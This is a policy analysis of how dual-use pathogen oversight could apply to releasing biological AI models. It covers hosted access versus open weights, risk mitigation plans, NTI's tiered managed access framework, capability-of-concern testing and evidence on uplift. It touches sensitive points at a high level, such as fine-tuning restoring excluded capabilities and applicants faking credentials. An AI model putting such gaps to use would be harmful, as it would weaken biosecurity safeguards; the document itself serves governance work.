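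Registers, inspections and destruction control materials reasonably well, but they have never worked for published information such as sequences and methods. They fail for published weights for the same reason, so publishing weights is much more like publishing a paper than mailing someone a virus. This makes the pathogen rules a less useful template for model releases, because the H5N1 dispute showed that control over publication was the least developed part of the system.

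Export law makes a similar distinction, but not consistently. Moulange and colleagues found in 2023 that the Commerce Department's rules exempted most software posted publicly online, while the State Department's rules had no such exemption for information. They thought it unclear how the two sets of rules applied to biological tools.

A reviewer can read a whole paper before it is published but cannot see everything that a model will produce, because users will ask about sequences its developers never considered. A mistaken decision to publish is therefore more likely with model weights than with a paper.

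A developer can host a model so that people can use it without receiving the weights, which isn't possible with a paper. Hosting provides some of the protections of a locked laboratory, because the developer has a list of users and can stop their work. The developer can therefore contain the weights until it publishes them or someone steals them. Theft of weights is harder to notice than theft of a pathogen, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

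### Leaving out dangerous data

Some developers try to make weights safe enough to publish by leaving worrying data out of the training, as Arc did with Evo 2. But users with the weights can partly restore the capabilities this removed. A reviewer should therefore judge an open model by what a competent user could turn it into, as well as by how it performs at release. For a hosted model, the reviewer can rely more on the data exclusion if the host controls any further training.

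Excluding data from an open model's training may still be worthwhile, since anyone who wants the missing abilities has to do extra work to restore them. The amount of work depends partly on whether they can get the excluded data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) therefore propose controlling a narrow set of newly created pathogen data before AI developers can obtain it. They argue that publishing models would be less worrying if the data needed to restore a dangerous ability were controlled.

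Approved scientists would work with the most sensitive data in a "trusted research environment", a secure computing system to which they would bring their code. The data would stay inside, and only results that passed a check could leave. Scientists who trained a model on highly hazardous data could not take the raw weights out. No other proposal for controlling information comes as close to a high-containment laboratory. British and American health researchers already use such systems for medical records, though not for training very large models.

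The proposal cannot recall data that are already public. It also assumes that particular kinds of data give models particular abilities, which researchers have yet to test properly. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some existing models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, without the experimental measurements that the proposal would guard most closely. If larger models can learn enough from ordinary sequences, controlling those measurements will achieve much less.

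They would also lift the controls for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because scientists need to share data quickly in an emergency. That is sensible, but the data would remain public after the outbreak ended.

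## Risk mitigation plans as conditions on release

Reviewers under the 2024 policy could allow a project on conditions, which the researcher and the institution set out in a risk mitigation plan. A developer could write a similar plan for a model, covering who may use it, what records the host keeps and which events would make the host withdraw it. Most of these conditions depend on control of the weights, so a plan that strictly limits the use of a hosted model could do little to limit the use of one whose weights are published.

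### How a plan worked under the 2024 policy

Once the institutional review entity had placed a project in Category 1 or Category 2, it and the lead researcher had 90 days to send the funding agency a draft risk mitigation plan, with their assessment of benefits and risks. The researcher could not start the experiments in question until the agency approved the plan, but the hold did not extend to the rest of the project.

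The committee oversaw the work and reviewed the plan at least once a year. The researcher sent the agency regular progress reports. If any work unexpectedly seemed to fall into either category, the researcher had to stop it and refer it to the committee. Within 30 days of learning that anyone had failed to follow the policy, the institution had to tell the agency and explain how it would prevent a repeat.

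For Category 2, the department's panel could choose warning points in advance. The U.S. Government gives the example of a pathogen whose ability to cause disease rises above a specified threshold. The agency would report this to the panel, which could review the project again. Setting the threshold early makes it harder for researchers to decide after an exciting result that it doesn't count as a warning point.

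Part F of the Implementation Guidance lists what a plan must contain. Most of the items are administrative, such as the names of the responsible people, the dates of each review and the project's category. The only substantive item is the risks the committee found and the strategy for dealing with them. Officials supplied a list of possible measures. Some would already be in place at a well-run laboratory, including trained staff and a system for tracking each agent from creation to destruction. Others were additions, such as redesigning an experiment or checking beforehand whether drugs and vaccines would work against the resulting agent.

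The menu also included a plan for communicating the results, which part G describes. The options ranged from full publication to none, and publication could also be delayed. Officials wanted researchers to choose at the proposal stage because they thought this reduced the risk more than deciding just before publication. Researchers also had to consider whether a shortened version would itself cause problems, such as public anxiety or misunderstanding.

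If these measures could not reduce the risk enough, the agency could ask for redactions or withhold funding, as under the 2012 policy. But nobody had to show that a measure worked. Officials suggested asking whether the plan would "effectively and measurably reduce the anticipated risk", but they did not require plans to include measurements. An institution could therefore submit a complete plan of sensible but untested precautions. The institution did not have to publish the details, and NIH never put the policy into regular use, so later developers have no collection of approved plans to learn from.

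### A release plan for a genome model

Suppose the university with three models wants to release its general genome model, which it trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans. It proposes to host the model for a year and then decide whether to publish the weights. The plan below adapts the elements of a 2024 plan. The committee is the university's review entity plus two members who build models but did not work on this one. The release officer works outside the project and can shut off the service without asking the developers.

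| Element of a 2024 plan | Counterpart for the model | Who carries it out | Check on compliance | Does it still bind after open release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named officials | A lead developer and a release officer | University | Yearly drill in which the officer suspends the service | No, because copies run elsewhere |
| Risks identified | Test results before and after fine-tuning, compared with tools that were public on a fixed date | Developers, then outside testers | Committee repeats a sample of tests | Results hold for the original file, not for altered copies |
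| Changes to the research design | Data exclusion | Developers, before training | Auditor searches the training data | Partly, because users can retrain the model |
| Timing of communication | Staged release: ten outside testers, then approved researchers, then a decision on the weights | Committee | No stage opens without signed test results | No |
| Inventory and access controls | Hosted access, with a log of users, queries and uploaded data | Hosting team | Auditor samples the logs every three months | No |
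| Biosecurity measures | Strict limits on who can copy the weights | Security office | Yearly test by an outside firm | No |
| Sharing with selected parties | User agreement with a stated purpose and a ban on sharing accounts | Legal office and users | Auditor compares stated purposes with the logs | A licence may bind users in law, but the university will miss most breaches |
| Reports of failures | Incident reports to the release officer within 24 hours and to the funder within 30 days | Staff and users | Auditor compares reports with the logs | People can still report, but the university can't act on their copies |
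| Duty to halt | Withdrawal triggers | Release officer | Committee reviews every suspension and every near miss | Stops only new downloads from the university |
| Yearly review | Fresh tests that take account of new tools | Committee | Dated report to the funder | Informs later versions only |

The withdrawal triggers need the most careful wording, because the release officer may have to act quickly and against the developers' wishes. The university might list four:

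- After a month of fine-tuning, outside testers get a better score on the committee's virus tasks than the best tool that was public on the fixed date.
- Someone obtains the weights without permission.
- A user's queries and stated purpose differ in a way the user can't explain, and the committee suspects an intention to cause harm.
- The host loses its logs for more than a day.

The fourth trigger concerns a failure of supervision rather than a danger in the model, but it belongs on the list because without logs nobody would know whether the third trigger had occurred.

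If the university published the weights after a year, only the data exclusion and the test results from the plan would still be useful, because the developers finish that work before publication. Every other row depends on someone continuing to supervise the users.

### Evidence for each measure

Data exclusion is the most tested measure in the plan. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested only that leaving virus and toxin data out of training "might" prevent dangerous designs. Later evidence from Evo 2 that this works is fairly good for a hosted model whose owner controls fine-tuning, but much weaker for an open one.

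The argument for placing conditions on hosted access is stronger than the evidence from practice. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, repeats NTI's case for monitoring users. However, a log records only what a user asked, and it may take an expert to tell whether the request was dangerous. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that keyword and output filters suit biology poorly because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do. They would put more weight on three tiers of user checks, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules.

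A filter that is too inaccurate for blocking may still help a host choose which users to question. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, one of whom is malicious, and its filter has a 90% chance of flagging that person but also flags 1% of honest users. The host would get about 100 flagged accounts, almost all belonging to honest users. Closing them all would be unfair to about a hundred scientists, but the host could manage to ask each one to explain their work.

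Biohub, a research organisation that hosts biological models, appears to do something like this. Scientists use its *Request for Research Access* form to apply to work with restricted keywords or sequences, and approval can take up to 30 days. The form controls only the hosted service, but BioPharm International (2026) describes Biohub's models as open source as well as available on several hosted platforms. If the published weights have the same abilities, the people who most need to be questioned can run a copy without filling in the form.

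NTI has suggested that a design tool could attach a signed record of how the user produced a sequence, which a DNA supplier could check when the user ordered the DNA. This measure might still have some effect after a model is released. Someone running a private copy could leave out the record, but a supplier could treat a missing record as a reason to examine the order more closely. That would help only if honest users routinely supplied records and suppliers routinely checked them.

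The evidence for user agreements is discouraging, given the alleged military use of Meta's models despite a licence that prohibited it. A signed agreement with a known scientist should work better than a click-through licence, because the developer knows whom to pursue. Incident reporting has a good precedent in the Federal Select Agent Program, whose laboratories report hundreds of minor releases a year. However, the law requires those laboratories to report, and the agency they report to already knows who they are. The US review rules created nothing similar for biological models.

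NIH set a withdrawal trigger when it added a limit on viral growth to the EcoHealth grant. A numerical limit makes it easier to tell whether a researcher has to stop, but only if the researcher measures the right thing and reports it. With a hosted model, an auditor can run the same tests without relying on the developer's report. GAO found that NIAID wrote the P3CO panel's conditions into two grants, which shows that a panel's conditions can become grant terms but not that they made the research safer.

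Few developers have tried any of this. NTI's *Risky Business* describes biological models, especially open protein-design tools, as having almost no safeguards. As far as anyone knows, misuse is too rare for a developer to judge a safeguard by counting attacks, so a better test would measure the safeguard's own performance. An auditor could submit applications from invented institutions and count how many the host approved, or measure how long the release officer took to suspend the service.

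Additional safeguards help less if they share a weakness. If four measures each stop half of all attempts at misuse and work independently, about 6% of attempts will get past all four. But if all four run on the same server, a person who steals the weights avoids all of them. Securing the weights therefore deserves more of the university's money than its one row in the table suggests.

### Microsoft's arrangement with IBBIS

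In October 2025, *Science* published a study by Microsoft and its partners of how well DNA suppliers' screening works on AI-designed proteins. Some of the data and code could have helped people misuse such proteins. The conflicting advice that James Diggans described at the National Academies workshop was probably about this study, since Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists him as a contributor. The researchers published the paper but gave control of the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

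Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how researchers can get access to the data and code, which are divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. A researcher gives IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request and is supposed to approve only legitimate scientists doing relevant work. Before receiving anything, the researcher signs an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it.

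Under the plan, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and administration permanently. According to Microsoft, this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for managing hazardous information.

In 2012 no agency wanted to run such a system for the H5N1 papers, and officials had only months to invent one. In this case the researchers found a willing organisation and paid for it before publication. They also had time, because they kept the work confidential while DNA suppliers improved their screening. Microsoft reports that suppliers around the world have adopted the improvements. This is the best available example of a delay with a clear end point, the kind recommended in part G. A similar delay would suit a model only if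 its developer could identify something that would make the model safer to publish later, such as a vaccine or better screening.

It is harder to tell how well the access system works, because Microsoft gives no figures for requests, approvals or refusals and does not say whether anyone has broken an agreement. Microsoft also does not define how far the risk must fall before IBBIS can declassify the material, or discuss export-control law, which caused much trouble in 2012 and could matter again if foreign scientists apply.

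The arrangement's independence is also open to question. One of the study's contributors, Tessa Alexanian, worked at IBBIS, so a scientist who suspects a mistake in the results must ask a contributor's organisation for the data needed to check them. This may cause no trouble in practice, and the endowment at least means IBBIS need not ask Microsoft for money every year. A developer who copied the arrangement could reduce the problem by letting refused applicants appeal to someone unconnected with the authors. The 2024 policy asked institutions to let researchers appeal against their committees' classifications, but did not ask for appeals for outsiders who wanted the results.

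Approved researchers receive the material itself, so IBBIS relies on them to keep it secure. That may be reasonable for files that interest a small group of specialists. A popular genome model would attract far more people, and a committee that spent an hour on each of 10,000 requests would need about five full-time staff for a year. A developer with that many users would probably do better to host the model and individually review only the few who need the weights. NTI's managed access framework sorts users in a similar way, and NTI sees access checks as a foundation for overseeing how people then use a tool.

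### What the plan became in 2026

The 2026 policy kept the term "risk mitigation plan" and much of the procedure. The researcher and the committee still write the plan, and the committee still reviews it at least once a year, but the agency must now approve any changes. A researcher must stop if the research changes in a way that raises the risk, and now also if its context does. This addition would be useful for models, because a new public tool or data set can make an old, unaltered model more dangerous.

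The plan's purpose has changed much more. In 2024 it described how researchers would do dangerous work safely. The U.S. Government now defines it as a plan to change the experiments and add safeguards so that no dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research happens. The government specifies that it is "not a plan on how to allow" DGOF or potential DGOF research.

The definition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy. Agencies may fund potential DGOF research after review, and the researcher must then follow the approved plan. But if the plan can't allow potential DGOF research, it is unclear what work the researcher may do under it. Perhaps the changes to the experiments are meant to make a dangerous outcome so unlikely that the work no longer counts as potential DGOF research, in which case a successful plan removes the project from the category that required the plan. Or perhaps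 officials meant only that a plan can't excuse a dangerous outcome. Agencies will have to choose between these readings in their guidance.

Some of the listed safeguards fit the new purpose poorly. Cybersecurity, limits on entry to laboratories and warning a journal before submitting a manuscript can keep a dangerous result away from people who would misuse it, but they can't prevent the result. Officials seem to have carried these measures over from the older kind of plan, in which the dangerous material was expected to exist.

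### Permission with conditions, or assurance of absence

The two policies offer a model developer different ways to justify a release. Under conditional permission, the developer admits the model could be dangerous and explains how it will supervise users, while under assurance of absence, it shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so supervision matters less.

Conditional permission suits hosted access much better than open weights, because only a host can enforce the conditions and change them as it learns more. A developer who wants to publish weights therefore has to show beforehand, with near certainty, that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

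Such assurance is harder to give for a model than for an experiment. A laboratory can avoid making a more transmissible virus by not doing the experiment or by using a harmless strain. A developer can leave the obvious data out of training, but the model may still learn something similar from the data that remain. Someone therefore has to test for the ability, and tests can't prove that it is completely absent. If a model produced a dangerous design once in every 100 attempts, a tester would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 attempts. The tester would need about 3,000 attempts to make that chance as low for a rate of one in 1,000. These figures also assume that the tests resemble what an attacker would try.

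The standard for open weights has to be a stated limit on risk rather than zero risk. For example, it could require that skilled testers, given a month and a fixed budget to fine-tune the model, gain no meaningful advantage over the tools already public on a chosen date. Supporters of open science could fairly object that this puts the burden of proof on people who have done nothing wrong. The burden is heavier for open weights because the developer would lose the means of correcting a mistake after release. A funder could help pay for the testers, which would matter most to small laboratories.

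The university's protein model should pass easily, because similar tools are already public. The genome model might pass or fail depending on what the testers achieved with fine-tuning, and a year of hosted access would give them time to find out. The model of viral spread would probably never pass if it worked well, because its purpose is to predict which changes help a virus spread. The university could still offer it under conditions. The public-health agency that wanted help choosing which variants to watch could get the predictions it needs through a hosted service or a supervised copy on its own servers.

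## NTI's managed access framework

A university that offers a model under conditions must still decide how strict to make them and which applicants meet them. In January 2026 NTI proposed a general scheme for making these decisions about biological models. To develop it, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello first studied six organisations that had restricted access to biological data or models, or were considering it. They then interviewed 15 more people and held a workshop on a draft.

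NTI starts from the principles that access should become stricter as a model's risk rises, and that security should be balanced against fair access for everyone with a legitimate use. NTI argues that hosting a model serves both security and access, because the host can monitor how people use it and users need neither expensive processors nor much programming skill.

### The four risk levels

The table summarises what NTI recommends for each level. The full model means the code, the training data and the weights.

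| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may receive the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs immunity-evading variants of one virus used in gene therapy, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the model | Identifiable, legitimate users |
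| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data on what different variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the model | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the model |

Above level 1, hosting a model lowers the required checks by one level. This simple rule gives the same reduction to a host that reads its logs every day and one that never reads them. NTI asks for "appropriate oversight" of hosted models but doesn't define a minimum.

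NTI would prefer experts to assign the level after a full assessment that covers how weapons programmes work, what other resources an attacker could use and who might attack. Most developers can't get that help. NTI therefore gives them a list of misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool, adapted from an index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The developer judges how far the model could contribute to any of them, then considers three factors that may raise the level:

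- The developer trained or validated the model on new experimental data, not only on public data.
- The model can produce working designs very different from anything in nature.
- The model works across a wide range of organisms.

The framework has no scores or thresholds. Of the three university models discussed earlier, the protein model fits level 1 and the general genome model closely matches the example for level 2. The model of viral spread probably belongs at level 4 if the university validated it with new laboratory measurements. If the university used only public sequences, one committee might choose level 3 and another level 4.

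Counting experimental validation as a risk factor makes sense, since a design tool shown to work is more worrying than an untested one. But it also lets a developer keep a model at a low level by not testing it. When Arc published Evo 2, the model resembled NTI's level 2 example. The later phage experiment produced the kind of result that NTI says may justify a higher level, but the weights were already public.

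### What users have to show

NTI's checks build on one another. It presents them as suggestions, and expects whoever runs the scheme to use judgement.

1. For an identifiable, legitimate user, the host checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. An institutional email address is the easiest proof, but membership of a group or a reasonable explanation can also count.
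2. For a user with a reason to use the model, the host also confirms the person's identity by a call or an official document. It looks for a link to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks, and for completion of a training course on misuse if one exists.
3. For a user with a specific project, the host also verifies the project plans. It can ask for grant documents or evidence of institutional support or oversight, or contact someone else at the institution who knows about the project.

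NTI borrowed many of its checks on users from companies that sell synthetic DNA. For orders that resemble a pathogen or toxin, those companies often also require a biosafety officer's signed approval. NTI accepts lighter checks because a model supplies a design but no physical material.

Recipients of a full level 2 model may pass it on only to other legitimate users, and recipients of a level 3 or 4 model may not pass it on at all. NTI suggests a signed agreement for the higher levels, or a protected system in which approved users can work with the weights but can't download them.

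Even at level 4, somebody outside the developer's organisation can get the full model. One of NTI's own case studies describes stricter access. A US national laboratory built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the American population, and its government sponsor wanted access restricted. When a federal agency needs results, the laboratory runs the model itself and briefs the agency. The framework has no level for a model that should stay with its developer.

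### Two applicants

Suppose two people want to use models at each level. One is a virologist at a university with an active biosafety committee. The other is an independent researcher who studies outbreaks in a country with no such committees. Both can immediately download a level 1 model or use a hosted level 2 model, because nobody vets users at those levels.

To download a level 2 model or query a hosted level 3 model, the virologist registers with a university email address and probably gets access within minutes. The independent researcher has only a personal address, which an automated check may reject. If a person reviews the application, the researcher has to wait but may well get access, since membership of a scientific network or a good explanation might be enough.

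Downloading a level 3 model or querying a hosted level 4 model requires stronger proof of identity and a reason for wanting access. A virologist with publications only has to wait for a video call. An independent researcher can show a passport and perhaps a conference talk. Without a talk or a paper, approval depends on whether the reviewer believes the researcher's explanation.

The virologist can download a level 4 model only for a specific project; general interest in the subject is not enough. With a grant and a colleague who can confirm the plan, the virologist passes once someone has checked the documents. The independent researcher would probably fail, because most of the evidence NTI suggests comes from an institution. However, NTI would let a platform run for a group of collaborators or grant holders accept membership or sponsorship as proof, so joining a funded international project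 may be the researcher's most realistic route.

Hosting matters much more to the independent researcher than to the virologist. If the developer of the level 4 model hosts it, the researcher needs no committee or grant, and has a fair chance of using a model that would otherwise be unavailable to them.

### Comparison with pathogen review

Under NTI's framework, the developer rates a model once and then checks each user. This suits a model that thousands of people may want to use for purposes nobody can list in advance, whereas P3CO's panel judged individual experiments planned in known laboratories. Each rating level also leads to a specific action, unlike assessments under the 2024 guidance on computational models.

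The framework is weaker on evidence and authority. NTI doesn't specify which tests a developer must run, and nobody is responsible for confirming the level. A developer who wants to publish can choose level 1 without breaking any law or losing funding. Funders could change that by making the framework a condition of their grants, which is how the US pathogen policies became binding.

Independent ratings would also help. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes the index behind NTI's list of scenarios. The index's compilers rated 57 leading tools, marking 13 "Red" for high concern and 15 "Amber" for case-by-case follow-up. RAND plans to keep such ratings up to date and offer developers a calculator for rating their own models, though the calculator will not certify that a model is safe.

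In 2004, NTI funded the National Academies study that named seven "experiments of concern", which, according to NTI, informed US dual-use policy. The new framework refers developers who are rating a model to those experiments and to the 2024 policy's guidance.

The framework also relies on institutions to vouch for users, which can provide little assurance. Under the July 2026 policy, an American university has no duty to assess what a purely computational project could enable, so the virologist's committee may have approved the laboratory work without ever considering the model. Where committees are weak, honest applicants can't produce the paperwork, and dishonest ones may find an institution that will sign without checking. Logging how people design sequences could face a similar problem. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026),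 which proposes such logs, lists institutions' limited capacity to review them as one of three main obstacles.

NTI's checks also focus on who users are and what they intend, and give little attention to whether they can work safely, which was P3CO's fifth criterion. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, warns that AI may increase the number of "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories, who may mean no harm but work with dangerous materials at the edge of normal safety rules. The independent researcher could pass every check honestly and still cause an accident. NTI only partly addresses this risk, by suggesting extra oversight for models connected to laboratory equipment.

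### Objections and replies

Small developers would struggle to pay for managed access. The smaller organisations NTI interviewed cited the cost of servers and of lawyers to write licences, and somebody also has to check users for as long as the model is available. NTI concedes that a laboratory with high staff turnover may find even simple registration hard to maintain. It wants funders to pay for hosting, shared platforms and standard licences. Level 2 need not cost much, because Hugging Face, where Arc posted Evo 2, already lets developers require users to register and accept a licence.

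Money would not remove the career incentive to publish. A University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* that they took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement. Most would not give the same credit for a managed release. NTI discusses similar pressure from journals and funders that require open data and tools, and wants platforms that meet those requirements, but it has no proposal for promotion committees.

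Lu and Lewis raised a broader objection about who should do the testing. In *Governance strategies for biological AI* (2025), they argued that making developers responsible for reducing risk can burden innovation, and that the usual focus on dual use draws attention away from the benefits. They proposed centralised assessments of what models can do. These would fit NTI's scheme because they would give small developers ratings they could not afford to produce themselves, and would take the decision away from the person who wants to publish.

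NTI acknowledges that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. To make access fairer, it proposes flexible criteria, human as well as automated review of applications, and free or low-cost hosted models. But flexible criteria could also admit an attacker who gives a reasonable explanation. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of when AI models refuse biological requests, notes that users can share or fake credentials and that verifying their identity does not establish their intent.

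CEPI faces the same dilemma in its plans for the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. It has promised clear, objective criteria, but CEPI reports that participants at its March 2026 workshop in Nairobi wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context. Fixed criteria make decisions more consistent and easier to appeal, while judging applications in context makes it easier to accommodate unusual applicants. A host could combine the two approaches by publishing several equivalent ways to pass each check.

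The host should also publish its refusal rates for each group of applicants, because an overall rate can hide unfairness. Suppose 900 honest applicants come from established universities and 100 from elsewhere, and the host wrongly refuses 1% of the first group and 20% of the second. The overall refusal rate is only 2.9%, but 20 of the 29 people refused come from the smaller group.

Some people who would be granted access may not apply for it. One of NTI's interviewees thought scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Other interviewees doubted that foreign scientists would readily use a platform run by the US government.

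Restricting one model achieves little if an equivalent is already public. The earlier figure, that 61.5% of potentially dangerous tools are fully open-source, appears to come from the same index. If so, eight of the 13 Red tools are fully open-source, and the framework offers no action for them. NTI's partial answer is to raise the level of models built on new experimental data, which rivals can't easily copy. Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI in February 2026, similarly calls it futile to remove existing data from the internet and wants to protect the data sets that will train future models. Even a closed model may not stay unique. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such a model from limited published information.

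### Adoption during 2026

In February Yassif said NTI would next define clearer risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. In September NTI still called the framework "proposed", and no developer appears to have announced releasing a biological model under the four levels.

Among funders, CEPI comes closest to adopting NTI's framework. It plans to tier access to its engine, with stricter checks for riskier tools and data sets. The plan is weak evidence that NTI has persuaded outsiders, because Carter also works as CEPI's biosecurity consultant and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio supports both projects. Technical development of the engine has just begun, so nobody has tested the checks on real users.

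A few developers of biological models had tiered access before NTI wrote its framework. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, on its servers, but gives the weights only to people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Commercial interests clearly shaped that rule, since it excludes drug company scientists however safely they work.

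Companies that make general AI models have adopted managed access faster. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users who want access to advanced capabilities. In April OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, which reasons about biology but is a language model, so it is not a biological model as this report uses the term. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply for access since 11 September.

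OpenAI's rules on affiliation are less flexible than NTI's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, applicants must have a business agreement with the company or belong to an academic laboratory at a US university. An independent researcher would not qualify. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* describes a separate biodefence programme that is open to non-profits and small groups and covers the cost for selected teams.

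It is hard to tell how well such vetting works. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' risk evaluations have mostly dealt with standard releases and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. *BioFirewall* (2026), one software system for running access tiers, leaves a slot for a user-verification service but does not supply one.

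The British government may soon provide an example involving biological models. In October it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, Basecamp Research, a British company, will give the lab access to its biology models, and Google DeepMind will "look to provide" trusted access to its specialised science models. Each company would deal with one known partner, which is much easier than judging thousands of strangers.

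Biohub has made its protein models open source rather than managing access to them, and it also plans to give researchers credits for computing on its servers, BioPharm International reports. NTI wants funders to offer that kind of subsidy to developers who manage access properly, but Biohub's credits make hosted use cheaper without limiting who can download the models.

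## Dual-use categories applied to model capabilities and training data

NTI's framework does not specify which abilities a developer should test or which results should count. A group of researchers centred on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has tried to fill that gap using the lists of worrying outcomes in the US research policies, such as a virus that spreads more easily. The policies cover experiments that might produce these outcomes. The researchers ask whether a model could help someone produce them, or whether training on a data set could give a model that ability.

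### From experimental outcomes to model capabilities

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues note that scientists and officials have debated for decades which experiments could cause serious harm, while AI developers have no comparable agreement about models. Biological models are meant to do by computer some of what laboratories do by trial and error, so if an experiment's outcome is worrying, the ability to predict or design that outcome is too. They call such an ability a "capability of concern".

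The capabilities are mostly the kinds of research listed in the policies, restated as tasks a model could perform. For example, the policies list work that helps a pathogen overcome immunity, so a matching capability is designing variants that evade immunity. An earlier preprint, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), matched capabilities to the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The published paper uses the 2024 policy's outcomes and its two categories.

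This lets reviewers judge a model without a physical pathogen, the requirement that kept every model out of Category 2. They also no longer need a list of organisms, so the university's model of viral spread would count even if its virus was on no list. Pannu and colleagues distrust such lists because biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, and because a list can make people less alert to what it omits. They accept that lists draw clear lines and still suit controls on physical samples. Checking a list takes a developer minutes, which is faster than testing a model to find out what it can do.

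The paper's list of capabilities is also partly a forecast. In 2025 it counted only one example, generating viral variants that evade immunity, as fully achieved and validated.

Pannu and colleagues would test first for the Category 2 capabilities, which could contribute to a pandemic in people, or to similar events in animals, plants or the environment. A toxin or a pathogen that does not spread can kill many people, but the harm is self-limiting. They also doubt that anyone could test for every possible misuse, and they warn in the preprint that trying would sacrifice too much knowledge. They recognise that this priority departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which pays more attention to smaller, more common accidents.

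Testers following this order would begin with abilities that models were less likely to have, because the National Academies committee found that existing tools could already design toxins but not a new virus. The scale of a pandemic probably still justifies this order. If a pandemic killed a million people and a toxin attack killed a hundred, the attack would have to be 10,000 times as likely to deserve equal attention.

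### Proxy tests before release

In the 2024 *Science* article *AI and biosecurity: the need for governance*, several of the same researchers proposed that governments require pre-release evaluations for only the highest-risk models. This would exempt most developers, many of whom are small academic groups. The evaluations would rely on proxy tests.

Directly testing whether a model can design a more dangerous virus would involve making the virus, which could cause the accident the test was meant to prevent. A proxy test measures a similar ability on a safer task, such as one with a harmless organism. It can show that a model is good at a type of problem and whether it does better than older models, but not that the ability carries over to a dangerous organism.

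Testing a model on a proxy can overstate or understate its risk. Evo 2 was trained on phages but not on human viruses, and it scores poorly on human viruses. A tester who used phages as the proxy might have overestimated its ability with human viruses. A model trained only on human viruses might fail the same phage test and appear safe. Testers therefore need to know what data a model was trained on before they choose a proxy. Even a well-chosen proxy tests only the ability to design a pathogen, not to make or spread one.

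The result can also go out of date when someone adds data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a July 2026 article, argues that pre-release evaluations should allow for plausible gains from extra biological data. Outsiders cannot easily judge what private company or government data would add, so a fine-tuning test on public data may understate what a well-resourced user could achieve.

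Pannu and colleagues want developers to tie each test to a threshold and an action chosen in advance, but they leave governments and scientists to set the thresholds. Standard tests did not exist either. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, had promised to evaluate their systems before release, but their statement did not define what counts as a dangerous capability.

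### The dispute over evidence of uplift

Some researchers doubt that the evidence of danger is strong enough to support any rules. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argue that a claim that AI raises biological risk needs a sound account of how a model would lead to harm and a reliable way to test that account. They found the existing accounts speculative and the tests immature.

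They reviewed four studies of uplift, the added ability to do harm that a model gives its user. All four concerned language models:

- A study of students reported potential for uplift, but had no comparison group that used only the internet.
- A RAND study with 45 participants made that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift.
- An OpenAI study with 100 participants also found none.
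- Anthropic reported minor uplift, with too little detail for outsiders to judge whether it was significant.

Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had assessed gain-of-function research for NIH, was involved in three of the four.

For biological models, Peppin and colleagues rely more on the tools' known weaknesses. Researchers searching for drugs found that AlphaFold's predicted shapes worked less well than shapes determined by experiment. Peppin and colleagues reason that if a leading tool has trouble with a use its makers intended, its value to an attacker is probably limited too. An attacker would also need rare skills and materials, which by some estimates only 30,000 people in the world have.

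The studies of language models are weaker evidence of safety than they may appear, because a small trial can easily miss a moderate effect. Pannu and colleagues note in a 2024 preprint that in one study, experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures, though not significantly. If the model made no difference and the measures were independent, this would happen about 3% of the time. But the measures were probably related, so the pattern is only suggestive.

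The phage experiment has since weakened the argument based on the tools' shortcomings, but the 2026 laboratory trial with beginners supports the emphasis on practical skill.

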